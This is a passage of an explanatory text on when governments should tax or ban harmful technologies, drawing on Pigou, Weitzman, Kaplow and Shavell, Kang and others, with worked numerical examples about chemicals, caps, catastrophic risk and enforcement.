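# Bans and Taxes for Harmful Technologies

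## What a corrective tax does and how a ban differs

Governments deal with harmful activities in two main ways. They tax some, such as drinking alcohol and burning petrol, and let people carry on if they pay. They ban others, such as fraud, and punish anyone who does them anyway. Governments treat technologies in both ways. Drivers pay duty on fuel, while a farmer who sprays a prohibited pesticide breaks the law. Economists and legal scholars have long argued about which treatment suits which harm, and one way into that argument is to ask why a factory pays for its smoke while a burglar goes to prison.

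The factory owner and the burglar both gain at other people's expense. Economists call this external harm, or a negative externality, meaning harm to people who neither chose the activity nor are paid for it. The relevant quantity for most decisions is the marginal harm, the extra harm that one more unit of the activity does. A factory's hundredth ton of smoke may do more damage than its first, and an owner considering another load of coal is deciding only whether to add the smoke from that load.

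A corrective tax is a charge on an activity equal to the external harm it does. Suppose a ton of smoke does £5 of damage to the neighbours' houses and washing. If the tax is £5 a ton, a factory owner will emit only the smoke that is worth more than £5 a ton to him and avoid the rest. On this view, some smoke should remain because its benefit exceeds its damage.

A ban forbids the activity and imposes a sanction, such as a fine, on anyone who does it. A tax puts a price on the activity but leaves it legal. Even if the fine and the tax are the same amount, someone who pays the fine has still broken the law, unlike someone who pays the tax.

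### Pigou's proposal

Economists also call the corrective tax a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959) of Cambridge. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) asked how well people pursuing their own interests use a country's resources, and where the state could improve the result. The tax got its name later, as Hawkins (2020) notes in *One Hundred Years Ago. The Book That Inspired the Carbon Price*. According to Medema (2020), Pigou applied Alfred Marshall's method of analysing the effect of one more unit to the harmful spillovers Henry Sidgwick had described, first in a 1912 book and then in *The Economics of Welfare*.

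The fourth edition of Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1932) compares what one more pound invested in a business returns to the investor (the private net product) with what it returns to society as a whole (the social net product). When the business does damage that it doesn't pay for, the investor's return is the larger of the two, and too much money is invested. Pigou gives many examples. A landowner preserves game, and the rabbits overrun the farm next door. A factory built in a residential area spoils it. Cars wear out the roads. The drink trade makes extra policemen and prisons necessary, as Bernard Shaw had remarked. A foreign loan can also be an example if it pays for a war.

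He had figures for the cost of smoke. In 1918 an investigator collected statements of weekly laundry costs from 100 working-class households in Manchester, a smoky town, and 100 in Harrogate, a clean one. The Manchester households spent 7½ old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Across the whole city, the extra spending came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting labour. Setting a corrective tax requires estimates of this kind, but this one covers only the harm to laundry.

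A better contract can't remove a harm of this sort, because the victims are not party to the contract. Pigou thought the state could remove it through "extraordinary restraints", most obviously taxes. His examples were the special taxes on drink and the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads. He added Marshall's suggestion that anyone building a house in an already crowded district should contribute towards free playgrounds. His examples did not include a tax on factory smoke, which later became the stock illustration. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, took the smoking factory as the standard case. He wrote that most economists had concluded from Pigou's kind of analysis that the factory owner should be liable for the damage or pay a tax that varies with the smoke.

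Pigou was also willing to regulate and forbid. The summary of contents in his first edition lists "sometimes by direct coercion" alongside taxes and subsidies, and names penal laws as a partial remedy for fraud. The fourth edition gives more detail. He wanted an authority with power to limit the number and height of buildings in a growing town, where each person's building affects everyone else. He thought the state might tax or prohibit competitive advertising, which merely pulls customers from one seller to another, if anyone could tell it apart from the useful kind. He also discussed prohibiting factory work by mothers, which he thought most harmful just before and after childbirth, and said any ban should come with relief for the families who lost the wages.

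Pigou came closest to comparing taxes and bans when he discussed fraud. With false weights and adulterated food, even the first unit is generally a net loss to society. He therefore argued that "no tax that yields a revenue" can be a complete remedy, and that the state must prohibit the activity absolutely. A tax yields revenue only if some sellers keep cheating and pay it, and their cheating is still a net loss. A tax high enough to stop all of the cheating would collect nothing and would in effect be a ban.

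*Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"* (Medema, 2006) quotes a 1935 lecture in which Pigou observed that even the most ardent believer in free markets wants the law to restrain robbery, repress fraud and enforce contracts. On this account, laws against robbery are part of what makes self-interest useful, so the question of how much to tax a burglary doesn't arise.

In the 1920 edition, Pigou warns that the failure of private industry does not by itself justify state intervention, because intervention might make things worse. In a later chapter, quoted on Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, he calls public authorities "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". Taylor also worries that almost any policy can be presented as correcting some external harm. The worry is fair, since Pigou himself counted as a harm the disappointment of a motorist who insists on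 owning the very latest car and sees a better model come out.

### Three users of a chemical

Suppose three firms want to use a chemical. Using it is worth £120,000 to the first firm, £70,000 to the second and £30,000 to the third, and each firm's use does £50,000 of harm to people living downstream. Without a tax or a ban, all three firms use it. They gain £220,000 in total, the people downstream lose £150,000, and the net value is £70,000.

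A corrective tax of 50 stops the firm that gains 30 while causing 50 of harm. The other two firms pay the tax and continue, with combined benefits of 190 and harm of 100, so the net value rises to 90. The tax doesn't change the net value directly, because the government receives the 100 that the firms pay. A ban stops all three firms, so the net value is 0.

Suppose instead that each use of the chemical does 130 of harm, which is more than any firm gains from it. If the tax is set correctly at 130, no firm will pay it, and the net value is 0, the same as under a ban. But if the regulator underestimates the harm and sets the tax at 100, the firm that values the chemical at 120 will pay the tax and use it, and the net value is minus 10. This is Pigou's tax that yields a revenue, since the government collects 100 while the neighbours lose 130.

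| Policy | Firms that use the chemical | Net value, harm of 50 per use | Net value, harm of 130 per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | All three | 70 | −170 |
| Tax of 50 | Those valuing it at 120 and 70 | 90 | −70 |
| Tax of 100 | The one valuing it at 120 | 70 | −10 |
| Tax of 130 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Ban | None | 0 | 0 |

Net value here means total benefit minus total harm, whoever enjoys the benefit and whoever suffers the harm. Economists call the policy with the highest net value efficient, and here one policy "does better" than another only if its net value is higher. This standard is disputed. With the tax at 50, the people downstream still suffer harm of 100, and net value is the same whether or not they receive the tax revenue. Pigou knew the measure was narrow. The 1920 edition defines economic welfare roughly as the part of welfare that can be related to "the measuring rod of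 money", and Medema reports that in the 1930s Pigou left it to students of ethics to decide whose welfare to count. Some critics object to selling permission to harm at all, whatever the net value.

In the example every use does the same harm, but often the marginal harm rises with the amount of the activity. The tax should then equal the marginal harm at the efficient level of activity, which may be far below the present level. *Market successes and failures*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, works through a case in which banana plantations use an invented pesticide, Weevokil, that pollutes the water fishermen depend on. Bananas sell for $400 a ton, and unrestrained plantations grow 80,000 tons a year, the last of which does $275 of damage to the fishermen. At the efficient output of 38,000 tons, the last ton costs the plantations $295 to grow and the fishermen $105 in lost income,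 which add up to the $400 price. So the right tax is $105 a ton.

The gap between those two figures is large enough to turn a tax into an unintended ban. A regulator who measured the damage at the present output and charged $275 a ton would leave the growers with $125 a ton. Even the cheapest ton costs them $200 to grow, so they would stop growing bananas.

Weevokil has a real counterpart, chlordecone, which banana growers used in Guadeloupe and Martinique. It was first listed as a carcinogen in 1979. On CORE Econ's account, any bananas produced with it cost society more than their market price. Like the chemical that does harm of 130, it would have been abandoned if growers had had to compensate their victims in full. They didn't have to, and the government banned it only in 1993. The pollution is likely to stay in the soil for 700 years. Because growers had alternatives, a tax or ban should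 have targeted chlordecone itself. A tax on bananas would have fallen just as heavily on growers who had already switched.

### Licences, caps and liability

Governments have options besides a tax and an outright ban. The example of the same three firms shows how these options differ when each use does harm of 50.

An absolute ban has no exceptions, but many laws that people call bans exempt certain uses or let an official license them. A ban with licences for the firms that value the chemical at 120 and 70 produces the same net value as the tax, 90. However, the official has to know which firms those are, and every firm has reason to exaggerate how much it values the chemical. Under a tax, each firm decides for itself whether using the chemical is worth the tax. A moratorium is a ban that ends at a set date or when stated conditions are met. While it lasts, the firms lose the same benefits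 and the neighbours avoid the same harm as under a permanent ban.

A cap is a limit above zero on the total amount of an activity. A cap of two uses can also give a net value of 90, but this depends on which firms get the permits. If the permits go to the firms that value the chemical at 120 and 30, the net value falls to 50, and if they go to the firms at 70 and 30, it falls to zero. Letting the firms trade permits should fix this, because the firm at 120 can always outbid the firm at 30. Without trade, the regulator has the same problem as in CORE Econ's banana example, where plantations differ in size and the right quota for each is hard to set.

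Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A firm that expects to pay its neighbours 50 for every use will make the same choice as a firm that expects to pay 50 in tax. The two policies differ in who receives the money and when. In CORE Econ's banana case, a cap, a tax and compulsory compensation all bring output down to 38,000 tons, and all three leave the plantations worse off than before. The cap costs the plantations only the profit on the bananas they no longer grow. The tax costs them that profit plus about $4 million a year, which goes to the government. Compensation goes to the fishermen and covers their losses. Efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another, but the plantations and the fishermen will care which one is chosen.

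### A ban as an infinite tax

In the table, the tax of 130 and the ban have the same result in both columns. No firm values the chemical at more than 120, so any tax above that figure stops all use. A ban therefore resembles a tax higher than anybody is willing to pay.

A regulator who can set a tax at any level can get the same result as a ban by setting the tax very high. The regulator can also choose any lower rate, so the best tax is at least as good as a ban, which is a puzzle for anyone who favours bans.

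Let *v* be what a use is worth to the user and *h* the harm it does. If the tax equals *h*, a use goes ahead only when *v* is greater than *h*, and it then adds *v* − *h*, a positive amount, to the net value. A ban allows no uses, so its net value is zero. The tax therefore does better than the ban if at least one user values the activity at more than the harm it does, and otherwise the two are equal.

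The proof assumes a regulator who knows the harm and can collect the tax at no cost, and both conditions are hard to meet. With alcohol, as Conversable Economist points out, the harm depends on who is drinking, so a single rate per bottle will charge the light social drinker too much and the drunk driver too little. The comparison is also generous to the ban, because it assumes that everybody obeys. Still, a regulator who met both conditions would never do worse with a tax than with a ban, so to justify banning a very harmful activity rather than taxing it heavily, one must also show that one of those two conditions fails.

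There are four main reasons a ban might be better than a tax. The regulator may not know how large the harm is and so set the tax too low, as with the tax of 100 on the nastier chemical. A tax may be harder to enforce than a ban. The people who do the harm may be unable to pay for it, as when a small firm can cause a disaster that costs many times everything it owns. Or the act may be a wrong that no payment makes acceptable, as most people would say of burglary.

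## Choosing between a tax and a ban when costs and harms are uncertain

The argument that a tax is never worse than a ban depends on the regulator knowing how much harm the activity does. In practice, regulators are unsure both of the harm and of how much the activity is worth to the people who do it. The best-known economic work on this problem deals mainly with uncertainty about the activity's worth, and it compares a tax with a cap rather than a ban. Readers can easily mistake its result for a case for bans.

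### A cap or a flat tax

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked whether a regulator should set a price or a quantity. A regulator with full knowledge can normally find a price that produces any given quantity, so the choice matters only when the regulator lacks information. Weitzman thought that theory gave little support to economists' general preference for prices. He pointed out that large companies almost never run their divisions by setting internal prices and letting managers maximise profit. Ford and General Motors tried something similar and went back to ordinary planning.

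His model concerned a good thing, such as clean air, that costs money to produce, but it can be adapted to a harmful activity, such as a firm's use of a chemical. If the firm uses *q* tons, one more ton is worth *a* + θ − *bq* to it, so each ton is worth less than the one before. The θ is a shock, such as a good or bad year for the firm's product, that the firm can see but the regulator can't. It has mean zero and variance σ². The marginal harm is *d* + *hq*, so *h* measures how steeply marginal harm rises as the firm uses more.

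Let *a* be £100, *d* £20, *b* 1 and *h* 3, and let θ be +10 or −10 with equal chance, so that σ is 10. The best cap is the amount at which the average marginal benefit, 100 − *q*, equals the marginal harm, 20 + 3*q*, which is 20 tons. The best flat tax is the marginal harm at that amount, £80 a ton. A firm facing this tax increases its use until one more ton is worth only £80, so it uses 30 tons in a good year and 10 in a bad one.

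The cap produces a net value of £1,000 in a good year and £600 in a bad year, an average of £800. The tax produces £900 and £500, an average of £700. The ideal amounts are 22.5 tons in the good year and 17.5 tons in the bad year. The firm can't respond to the shock under the cap, and it responds far too much under the flat tax.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Call the cap *Q*, where *a* − *bQ* = *d* + *hQ*, and set the tax at that common value. The firm then uses *Q* + θ/*b* tons. Compared with the cap, this has one advantage and one disadvantage:

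- In a good year the extra tons are worth more to the firm than the tax, and in a bad year the tons it gives up are worth less than the tax. Either way this adds θ²/(2*b*) to the net value.
- The tax stays at the marginal harm for *Q* tons while the true marginal harm moves up or down with use. This mismatch takes away *h*θ²/(2*b*²).

The average of θ² is σ², so the advantage of the flat tax over the cap is

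σ²/(2*b*) − *h*σ²/(2*b*²) = σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²).

In the example, flexibility is worth £50 on average and the mismatch costs £150, so the cap does better by £100. If *h* is only 0.25, flexibility is still worth £50 but the mismatch costs £12.50, so the tax does better by £37.50. A flat tax therefore does better than a cap when marginal harm rises slowly compared with the fall in marginal benefit, and worse when it rises steeply.

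When harm rises steeply, there is usually a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government could offer airlines a price per flight, but if it set the price too low, it would get too few flights, so it would do better to order the number it needs.

A flat tax also does badly when firms respond strongly to price. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.5 while *h* stays at 3, the cap's advantage grows from £100 to £500. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice more often than quantities can, and that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

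The formula leaves out uncertainty about the level of harm. If *d* is equally likely to be £10 or £30, the tax and the cap are both too lax in one case and too strict in the other, and the average difference between them doesn't change. But it stays the same only if the shock to harm is unrelated to the shock to benefit. Suppose instead that *d* is £30 in exactly the years when the firm wants the chemical most, and £10 in the others. With *h* at 0.25, the tax's advantage of £37.50 becomes a disadvantage of £62.50, because the tax lets the firm expand when expansion does the most damage.

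The number of firms also affects the choice. Suppose ten small firms replace the single firm, with the same total average demand, and each has its own independent shock of the same size. A good year for one firm is often a bad year for another, so the total amount varies much less under a tax. With *h* at 3, the cost of the mismatch falls from £150 to £15, and the tax now does £35 better than a separate fixed quota for each firm. But if the firms can trade their quotas, the chemical goes to whichever firms want it most that year. Trade adds £45 to the value of the cap, so the cap again does better than the tax, by £10. The choice between a tax and a tradable cap therefore still depends on the comparison of slopes. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that the same comparison applies to each government's choice when several governments' pollution crosses borders,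 provided that their uncertainties are independent.

### A tax that follows the harm

The analysis so far assumes a single tax rate. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argued that Weitzman's case for quantities depended entirely on this restriction, and that there was little reason for it. If each additional ton does more harm than the last, the tax rate can rise to match.

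In the example with *h* at 3, the regulator would follow the harm schedule 20 + 3*q*, charging £23 for the first ton, £50 for the tenth and £80 for the twentieth. In a good year the firm stops at 22.5 tons, where 110 − *q* equals 20 + 3*q*. In a bad year it stops at 17.5 tons. These ideal amounts give an average net value of £812.50, compared with £800 for the cap and £700 for the flat tax. The regulator doesn't need to know whether it is a good year, because the firm knows and the tax makes the firm take account of the harm.

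Weitzman had defended his restriction by arguing that a single price and a single quantity are simple messages that people understand and that governments have traditionally used. Kaplow and Shavell replied that taxpayers already cope with an income tax whose rates rise with income. They added that a cap is itself a peculiar tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, and that this would be the best shape for a tax only by coincidence.

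The reply assumes that the regulator knows the whole harm schedule, including the harm done by amounts that nobody has yet used. But the regulator can set a rising tax that charges for harm without knowing anything about the firm's benefits. To choose the best cap or the best flat tax, they would need to know both the harm schedule and the likely range of benefits.

Kaplow and Shavell also argued that when a regulator is unsure of the harm, the tax should follow the expected harm, which is the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. They guessed that many people favour quantity limits because a limit seems to protect better against a large harm, and they called this a mistake. The expected harm already includes a small chance of a large harm, so the tax reflects it.

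A regulator can also be wrong without knowing it. Suppose that *h* is 3 but the regulator believes it is 1. A tax schedule based on that belief leads the firm to use 45 tons in good years and 35 in bad ones, and the average net value is zero. A cap based on the same belief would be 40 tons, which also gives zero. Both policies do no better than a ban, and if the regulator had believed *h* was even smaller, both would have done worse. Overestimating harm loses less value. A regulator who takes *h* to be 7 sets a cap of 10 tons and still gets £600 of the possible £800. A ban therefore has some appeal as protection against regulators who systematically underestimate harm, but none as protection against uncertainty that regulators have already averaged in correctly.

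With many firms, the rising tax is harder to run because the harm from one firm's extra ton depends on how much the others are using. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that firms would soon learn to predict the rate, as they do raw material prices, or that the state could announce a rate for each period and correct it after seeing the total. They saw this as a further advantage over quotas, since a regulator who sets the quantity doesn't learn what firms would have chosen. Correcting the rate afterwards works well for sulphur dioxide, where a week of excess emissions does limited damage, but is much less reassuring when the first mistake can't be undone.

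### When the best cap is zero

Weitzman and his critics disagree about how to reach an amount near 20 tons, so his formula does not support a ban, which allows none. In the example, a ban has a net value of zero in both good and bad years. The cap is worth £800 more, and even the flat tax, the worst of the three other policies, is worth £700 more.

A ban is also the best cap if even the first ton does more harm than it is worth on average. Suppose *d* is £105, so the first ton's harm exceeds its average value of £100. In a good year the first ton is worth £110, so the firm would still use 1.25 tons under a tax that follows the harm schedule, but the gain over a ban averages only about £1.60 a year. A government could reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the trouble of collecting the tax.

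The case for a ban is much stronger when some of the harm comes with any use, however small. For example, the first few rabbits released on an island may do nearly all the damage that rabbits will ever do there, because they breed, so later releases add little. Suppose that using any amount of the chemical causes a fixed harm of £2,000, on top of the harm that rises with each ton.

| Policy (with *h* at 3) | Tons in a good year | Tons in a bad year | Average net value (£) | Average net value with a fixed harm of £2,000 (£) |
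|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 tons | 20 | 20 | 800 | −1,200 |
| Flat tax of £80 a ton | 30 | 10 | 700 | −1,300 |
| Tax rising with marginal harm | 22.5 | 17.5 | 812.5 | −1,187.5 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ban now does best by a wide margin. A tax per ton misses the fixed harm because it charges only for the harm that each further ton adds. Once the firm has started, that added harm is still 20 + 3*q*, so a regulator who measures it carefully will set the same tax as before. A tax of more than £110 a ton would stop all use, but it would not be based on the harm of each ton.

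Experimenting with small changes doesn't help either. Starting from 20 tons, tightening the cap a little slightly reduces net value, even though cutting to zero would increase it by £1,200. Kaplow and Shavell note that where marginal harm doesn't rise steadily, a regulator who moves step by step may settle on an amount that is better than nearby amounts but still far from the best.

A tax would work if it included an entry charge, a lump sum of £2,000 that the firm would pay on top of the tax on each ton if it used any of the chemical. Even in a good year, the chemical is worth only £1,012.50 to the firm after the tax on each ton, so the firm wouldn't pay £2,000 to start using it, and the result would be the same as under a ban. A tax equal to the whole harm, as Kaplow and Shavell intended, would include this charge.

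The entry charge does better than a ban if the fixed harm is smaller. If that harm is £900, the firm would pay the charge in a good year, leaving a net value of £112.50, and would stay out in a bad year. The average net value is £56.25, compared with zero under a ban and a loss of £100 under a cap of 20 tons.

So a fixed harm doesn't by itself refute the view that the best tax is at least as good as a ban. But the tax must have the right form, and the regulator must have noticed the fixed harm and measured it. The charge is also harder to apply when several firms want to use the chemical and the first to use it causes the whole harm. If five firms would each gain £500, their total gain of £2,500 exceeds the £2,000 harm, but none of them would pay £2,000 to go first. They would have to agree on how to share the charge.

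### Very unlikely and very large harms

For some technologies, the fixed harm is a small probability of a disaster. The natural entry charge is the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss. If the disaster would cost £1 billion and has a one in a thousand chance, the charge is £1 million.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that total expected harm may be infinite, depending on how fast the probability of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. If a disaster ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step in size adds a tenth as much expected harm as the one before, and the total soon levels off. If it is only ten times less likely, every step adds the same amount, and the total grows for as long as larger disasters remain possible.

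The tail of a probability distribution is its far end. Weitzman calls a tail thin if its probabilities fall at least as fast as an exponential curve, as they do for a bell curve, and fat if they fall more slowly. He argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people learn about them from limited experience. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width. People can estimate the width from past observations, but a finite number of observations can't rule out that the true curve is wider than it looks. When people average over the possible widths, the resulting distribution has fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but they remain fat by Weitzman's definition because disasters are rare and the data contain few or none of them.

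Weitzman then assumed, as the standard economic model does, that a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and that its value rises without limit as a person's consumption falls towards nothing. Everybody is very poor in the worst futures, so those futures get enormous weight. With a fat tail, the weight grows faster than the probability shrinks as outcomes get worse. People today should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount to secure one sure unit of consumption in the future, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

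His example was climate change. He used 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reviewed in 2007, and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. From these he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought their crudeness was a reason to take them more seriously, because vaguer knowledge makes extreme outcomes more probable (a "fatter tail").

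The theorem would be a problem for any corrective tax, because a regulator can't set a tax equal to an infinite expected harm. It doesn't show that a ban is better, either. The same reasoning would justify banning almost anything that might conceivably end in catastrophe, and giving up a technology may also carry a small chance of catastrophe. If both choices have an infinite expected harm, the calculation can't rank them.

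William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distribution, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus explained in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that these conditions concern the structure of uncertainty and people's preferences. Losses must have no known upper limit, and the value of an extra pound must rise without limit as people become poorer. If either condition fails, the expected harm may be finite, which would make ordinary cost-benefit analysis possible again.

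Weitzman accepted that there has to be some limit. He proposed a figure like the value of a statistical life that governments use to assess road safety, but for civilisation or the natural world. This makes the answer finite, but it depends heavily on the figure, which nobody knows how to choose. He thought the analysis would then focus mostly on how much to pay for insurance against catastrophe, and much less on interest rates, which had dominated the climate policy debate.

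Even when experts agree on a limit to the worst loss, the highest estimate of its probability largely determines the charge. Suppose that the worst loss is £1,000 trillion, and that one expert puts its probability at one in a million and another at one in ten thousand. The expected harm is £1 billion on the first estimate and £100 billion on the second. A regulator who gives the two experts equal credence should charge £50.5 billion, nearly all of it because of the more pessimistic estimate. A project worth £10 billion would go ahead if the charge were £1 billion, but not at £50.5 billion. Disagreement among experts about a very small probability is therefore a reason for a charge high enough to act as a ban on all but the most valuable projects.

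Whether that favours banning a technology or only reducing its use depends on how the risk grows. In the climate case, each additional ton of greenhouse gas increases the danger, which favours a tight cap or a steep tax. If a technology's first use carries most of the danger, the risk works like the fixed harm of £2,000, and the choice is between no use and a great deal of use.

### Users who do different amounts of harm

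The discussion so far has assumed that each ton does the same damage whoever uses it. But the harm from many products, such as alcohol, depends on the user. Fleischer (2015), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, argued that academics who propose taxes on sugar, guns or alcohol tend to forget this. A uniform tax is easy to design only if each person's next unit does about the same harm. He thought a corrective tax was likely to be the best policy in only two situations. In the first, the harm resembles global pollution, such as carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it comes from. In the second, officials can easily see and classify the differences in harm, as with a congestion charge that depends on the time and place of driving. Elsewhere, he thought, most taxes on vices raise money without changing behaviour.

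The three firms that valued a chemical at £120,000, £70,000 and £30,000 can illustrate his point. Suppose the firm that values it most does £200,000 of harm and the other two do £20,000 each, so the average harm is £80,000. A tax equal to the average harm makes the two less harmful firms stop using the chemical while the dangerous one continues, for a net value of minus £80,000. Lower taxes also give a negative net value, because the dangerous firm continues at any tax below £120,000. A ban gives zero, which is better than any tax that leaves somebody using the chemical. Stopping only the dangerous firm would give a net value of £60,000, but the regulator can't tell which firm that is.

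If instead the firm that values the chemical least causes £200,000 of harm and the others cause £20,000 each, the average is still £80,000. A tax at that level leaves only the firm that values the chemical most still using it, for a net value of £100,000. A tax of £50,000 would leave the two less harmful firms using it and reach the ideal of £150,000. So how well a uniform tax works depends on whether the people who most want to do something also do the most harm by it.

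*Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang 2024) derives general conditions for the best policy when a regulator knows how harm varies with demand across the population but can't observe the harm any individual does. The regulator can set any schedule of prices, not just a flat rate. If the people who want guns most are also expected to do the most harm per gun, and that harm is high enough, the best policy is a complete ban. If the harm is somewhat lower, the best policy may include a limit on the number each person can buy.

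Few regulators have such detailed knowledge. A second paper, *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026), shares Weitzman's title. It assumes that the regulator knows demand and the average harm per unit, but not whose use causes the harm, and judges each policy by its worst case. Asking people how much harm they cause wouldn't help, because nobody has a reason to answer truthfully. The regulator can observe only who wants more of the technology and who wants less.

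Suppose there are two users, one heavy and one light. One more ton is worth £(100 − *q*) to the heavy user and £(40 − *q*) to the light user, where *q* is the number of tons that user already uses. The average harm is £20 a ton, but both users may do £20 of harm a ton, or one may do £40 and the other none.

| Policy | Tons (heavy, light) | Both do £20 of harm a ton | Heavy user does it all | Light user does it all |
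|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 100, 40 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| Tax of £20 a ton | 80, 20 | 3,400 | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| Ceiling of 60 tons each | 60, 40 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 3,400 |
| Ban | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under every policy that allows some use, the worst case is that the heavy user does all the harm. The ceiling then gives £2,600 and the tax £2,200, and no other flat tax has a better worst case. Because total harm in the worst case depends only on the heaviest user's consumption, cutting the light user's consumption loses benefits without improving the worst case. The regulator should therefore limit the largest amounts and leave everybody else alone. Kang proves that a ceiling is then better than every alternative, including complicated price schedules, and gives the American limits on buying pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, as a real example.

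If the regulator knows that people who want more of the good do more harm per unit, the ceiling remains the best policy. If the regulator knows that they do less harm per unit, Kang finds that a flat tax equal to the average harm is best. This is why the tax does best in the last column of the table.

The ceiling becomes a ban when each person either uses the thing once or doesn't use it. If the three firms cause an average harm of £80,000, or £240,000 in total, then in the worst case the firm that values the chemical most causes all of it. Any policy that lets that firm use the chemical risks £240,000 of harm for at most £220,000 of benefit, so the cautious regulator bans it. If the average harm is £50,000, free use is worth £70,000 however the harm is divided among the firms. A tax of £50,000 would make the firm that values the chemical least stop using it, but in the worst case all £150,000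 of harm would remain, for a net value of £40,000. So the cautious regulator either bans the chemical or leaves it unrestricted, and never chooses the tax.

This result comes closer than any other in these models to justifying a ban on grounds of ignorance, and it depends on judging policies by their worst case. If the firm that values the chemical least is the dangerous one, a ban loses £150,000 that a well-chosen tax would have kept. Kang warns that the result describes the best choice when information is scarce, and that regulators should also consider paying for more information. Even a rough idea of whether keen users are the dangerous ones can make a tax the better choice than a limit.

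Governments can also use both. *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (Christiansen and Smith, 2009) examines combinations of taxes and rules, such as tobacco duty and bans on smoking at work. In theory a bar could charge more for each successive drink, but governments collect excise duties long before alcohol reaches the bar, so earlier closing times may be a better way to reduce late-night drunkenness. Rules that make a product inconvenient to buy are a slight burden on occasional buyers but a heavy one on frequent buyers, so they can work like a tax that rises with use. Christiansen and Smith add that a complete ban is the easiest limit to monitor, because any activity at all is evidence of a violation.

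### Bans as information for buyers

Buyers may know as little about the harm as regulators do. When a government bans the most dangerous products, buyers can reasonably infer that the remaining ones are safer. They can infer much less from a tax, because governments tax things for many reasons and sellers usually include the tax in the price.

Wickelgren's *Optimal privacy regulation when consumers make inferences from regulatory policy* models products that may expose their users' personal data. The harm from a product may be high, medium or low. The government knows which it is, but buyers must spend time and effort to find out. In the model, buyers can infer something about the harm from a ban but not from a tax.

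Suppose a free online service has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. The dangerous version does £100 of harm to each user and the safe version does £10, and finding out which it is takes £8 worth of effort. An ordinary user values the service at £40. Using it without investigating would gain this user only £3 on average, because the expected harm is £37. Investigating first and using the service only if it is safe is better, with an average gain of £13. If the government bans the dangerous version, the user can skip the investigation, and the average gain rises to £21. A tax that the company pays out of its own revenue wouldn't save anybody the £8.

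The ban also costs keen users an average of £6 each. A keen user values the service at £120 and would gain £20 even from the dangerous version, but the ban removes that option. In this example the ban is better as long as there are fewer than four keen users for every three ordinary ones. Wickelgren reaches the same kind of conclusion in general. If buyers can inform themselves at very low cost, the government should neither tax nor ban the dangerous version. As finding out becomes more expensive, a ban can become better than any tax.

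The argument depends heavily on the assumption that there is no easier way to inform people of the danger. Wickelgren argues that a short warning gives people too little information, since the harm differs from person to person, and that a detailed one takes nearly as much effort as finding out for oneself. A well-publicised tax on dangerous services would presumably also give people some information. How reliably people can infer danger from a ban also depends on the government's record. If officials ban safe products or leave dangerous ones on sale, buyers who trust them will be misled.

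In this model, the service harms the people who use it, so learning about the harm gives them a reason to stop. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on others. For example, a factory owner may learn from a ban that a chemical poisons the river, but other people use that water. The information is most useful when users bear part of the harm themselves, or when the neighbours can protect themselves once they know about it.

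## Enforcing a ban compared with collecting a tax

The comparison so far has assumed that everybody obeys the rules. In practice, somebody has to find the people who don't comply, prove it and punish them. Including these costs can make either a ban or a tax the better choice. A ban may be cheaper to enforce than a tax because anyone can see a breach, but banning something that people badly want can cost more than the harm it prevents.

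### Sunday liquor sales

American "blue laws" forbid shops from selling liquor on Sundays. A government could instead put an extra tax on Sunday sales, and anyone who badly wanted a bottle that day could pay it. But as Glaeser and Shleifer explain in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), a shopkeeper could avoid the tax by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to work through the books to catch him. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open. Passers-by can also report an open liquor shop, but they can't tell whether its owner has paid a Sunday tax.

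In their model, enforcers care only about convictions. An enforcer may be an official who wants promotion, a competitor, or a neighbour who wants to stop a building that would block his view. Proving a case in court costs the same for a breach of a ban as for an unpaid tax, but only the unpaid tax costs money to find. Suppose a conviction is worth £5,000 to an inspector, proving a case costs £2,000, and finding an unpaid tax costs £4,000. The inspector gains £3,000 by prosecuting someone who breaks a ban and loses £1,000 by pursuing someone who dodges a tax. He therefore never looks for tax dodgers, so nobody pays the tax.

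Suppose that the three firms that valued a chemical at £120,000, £70,000 and £30,000 each do £100,000 of harm by using it, and that the tax is £100,000.

| Value of a conviction to the enforcer | Net value with the tax (£) | Net value with a ban (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Under £2,000 | −80,000 (nobody enforces it) | −80,000 (nobody enforces it) |
| £2,000 to £6,000 | −80,000 (nobody enforces it) | 0 |
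| Over £6,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

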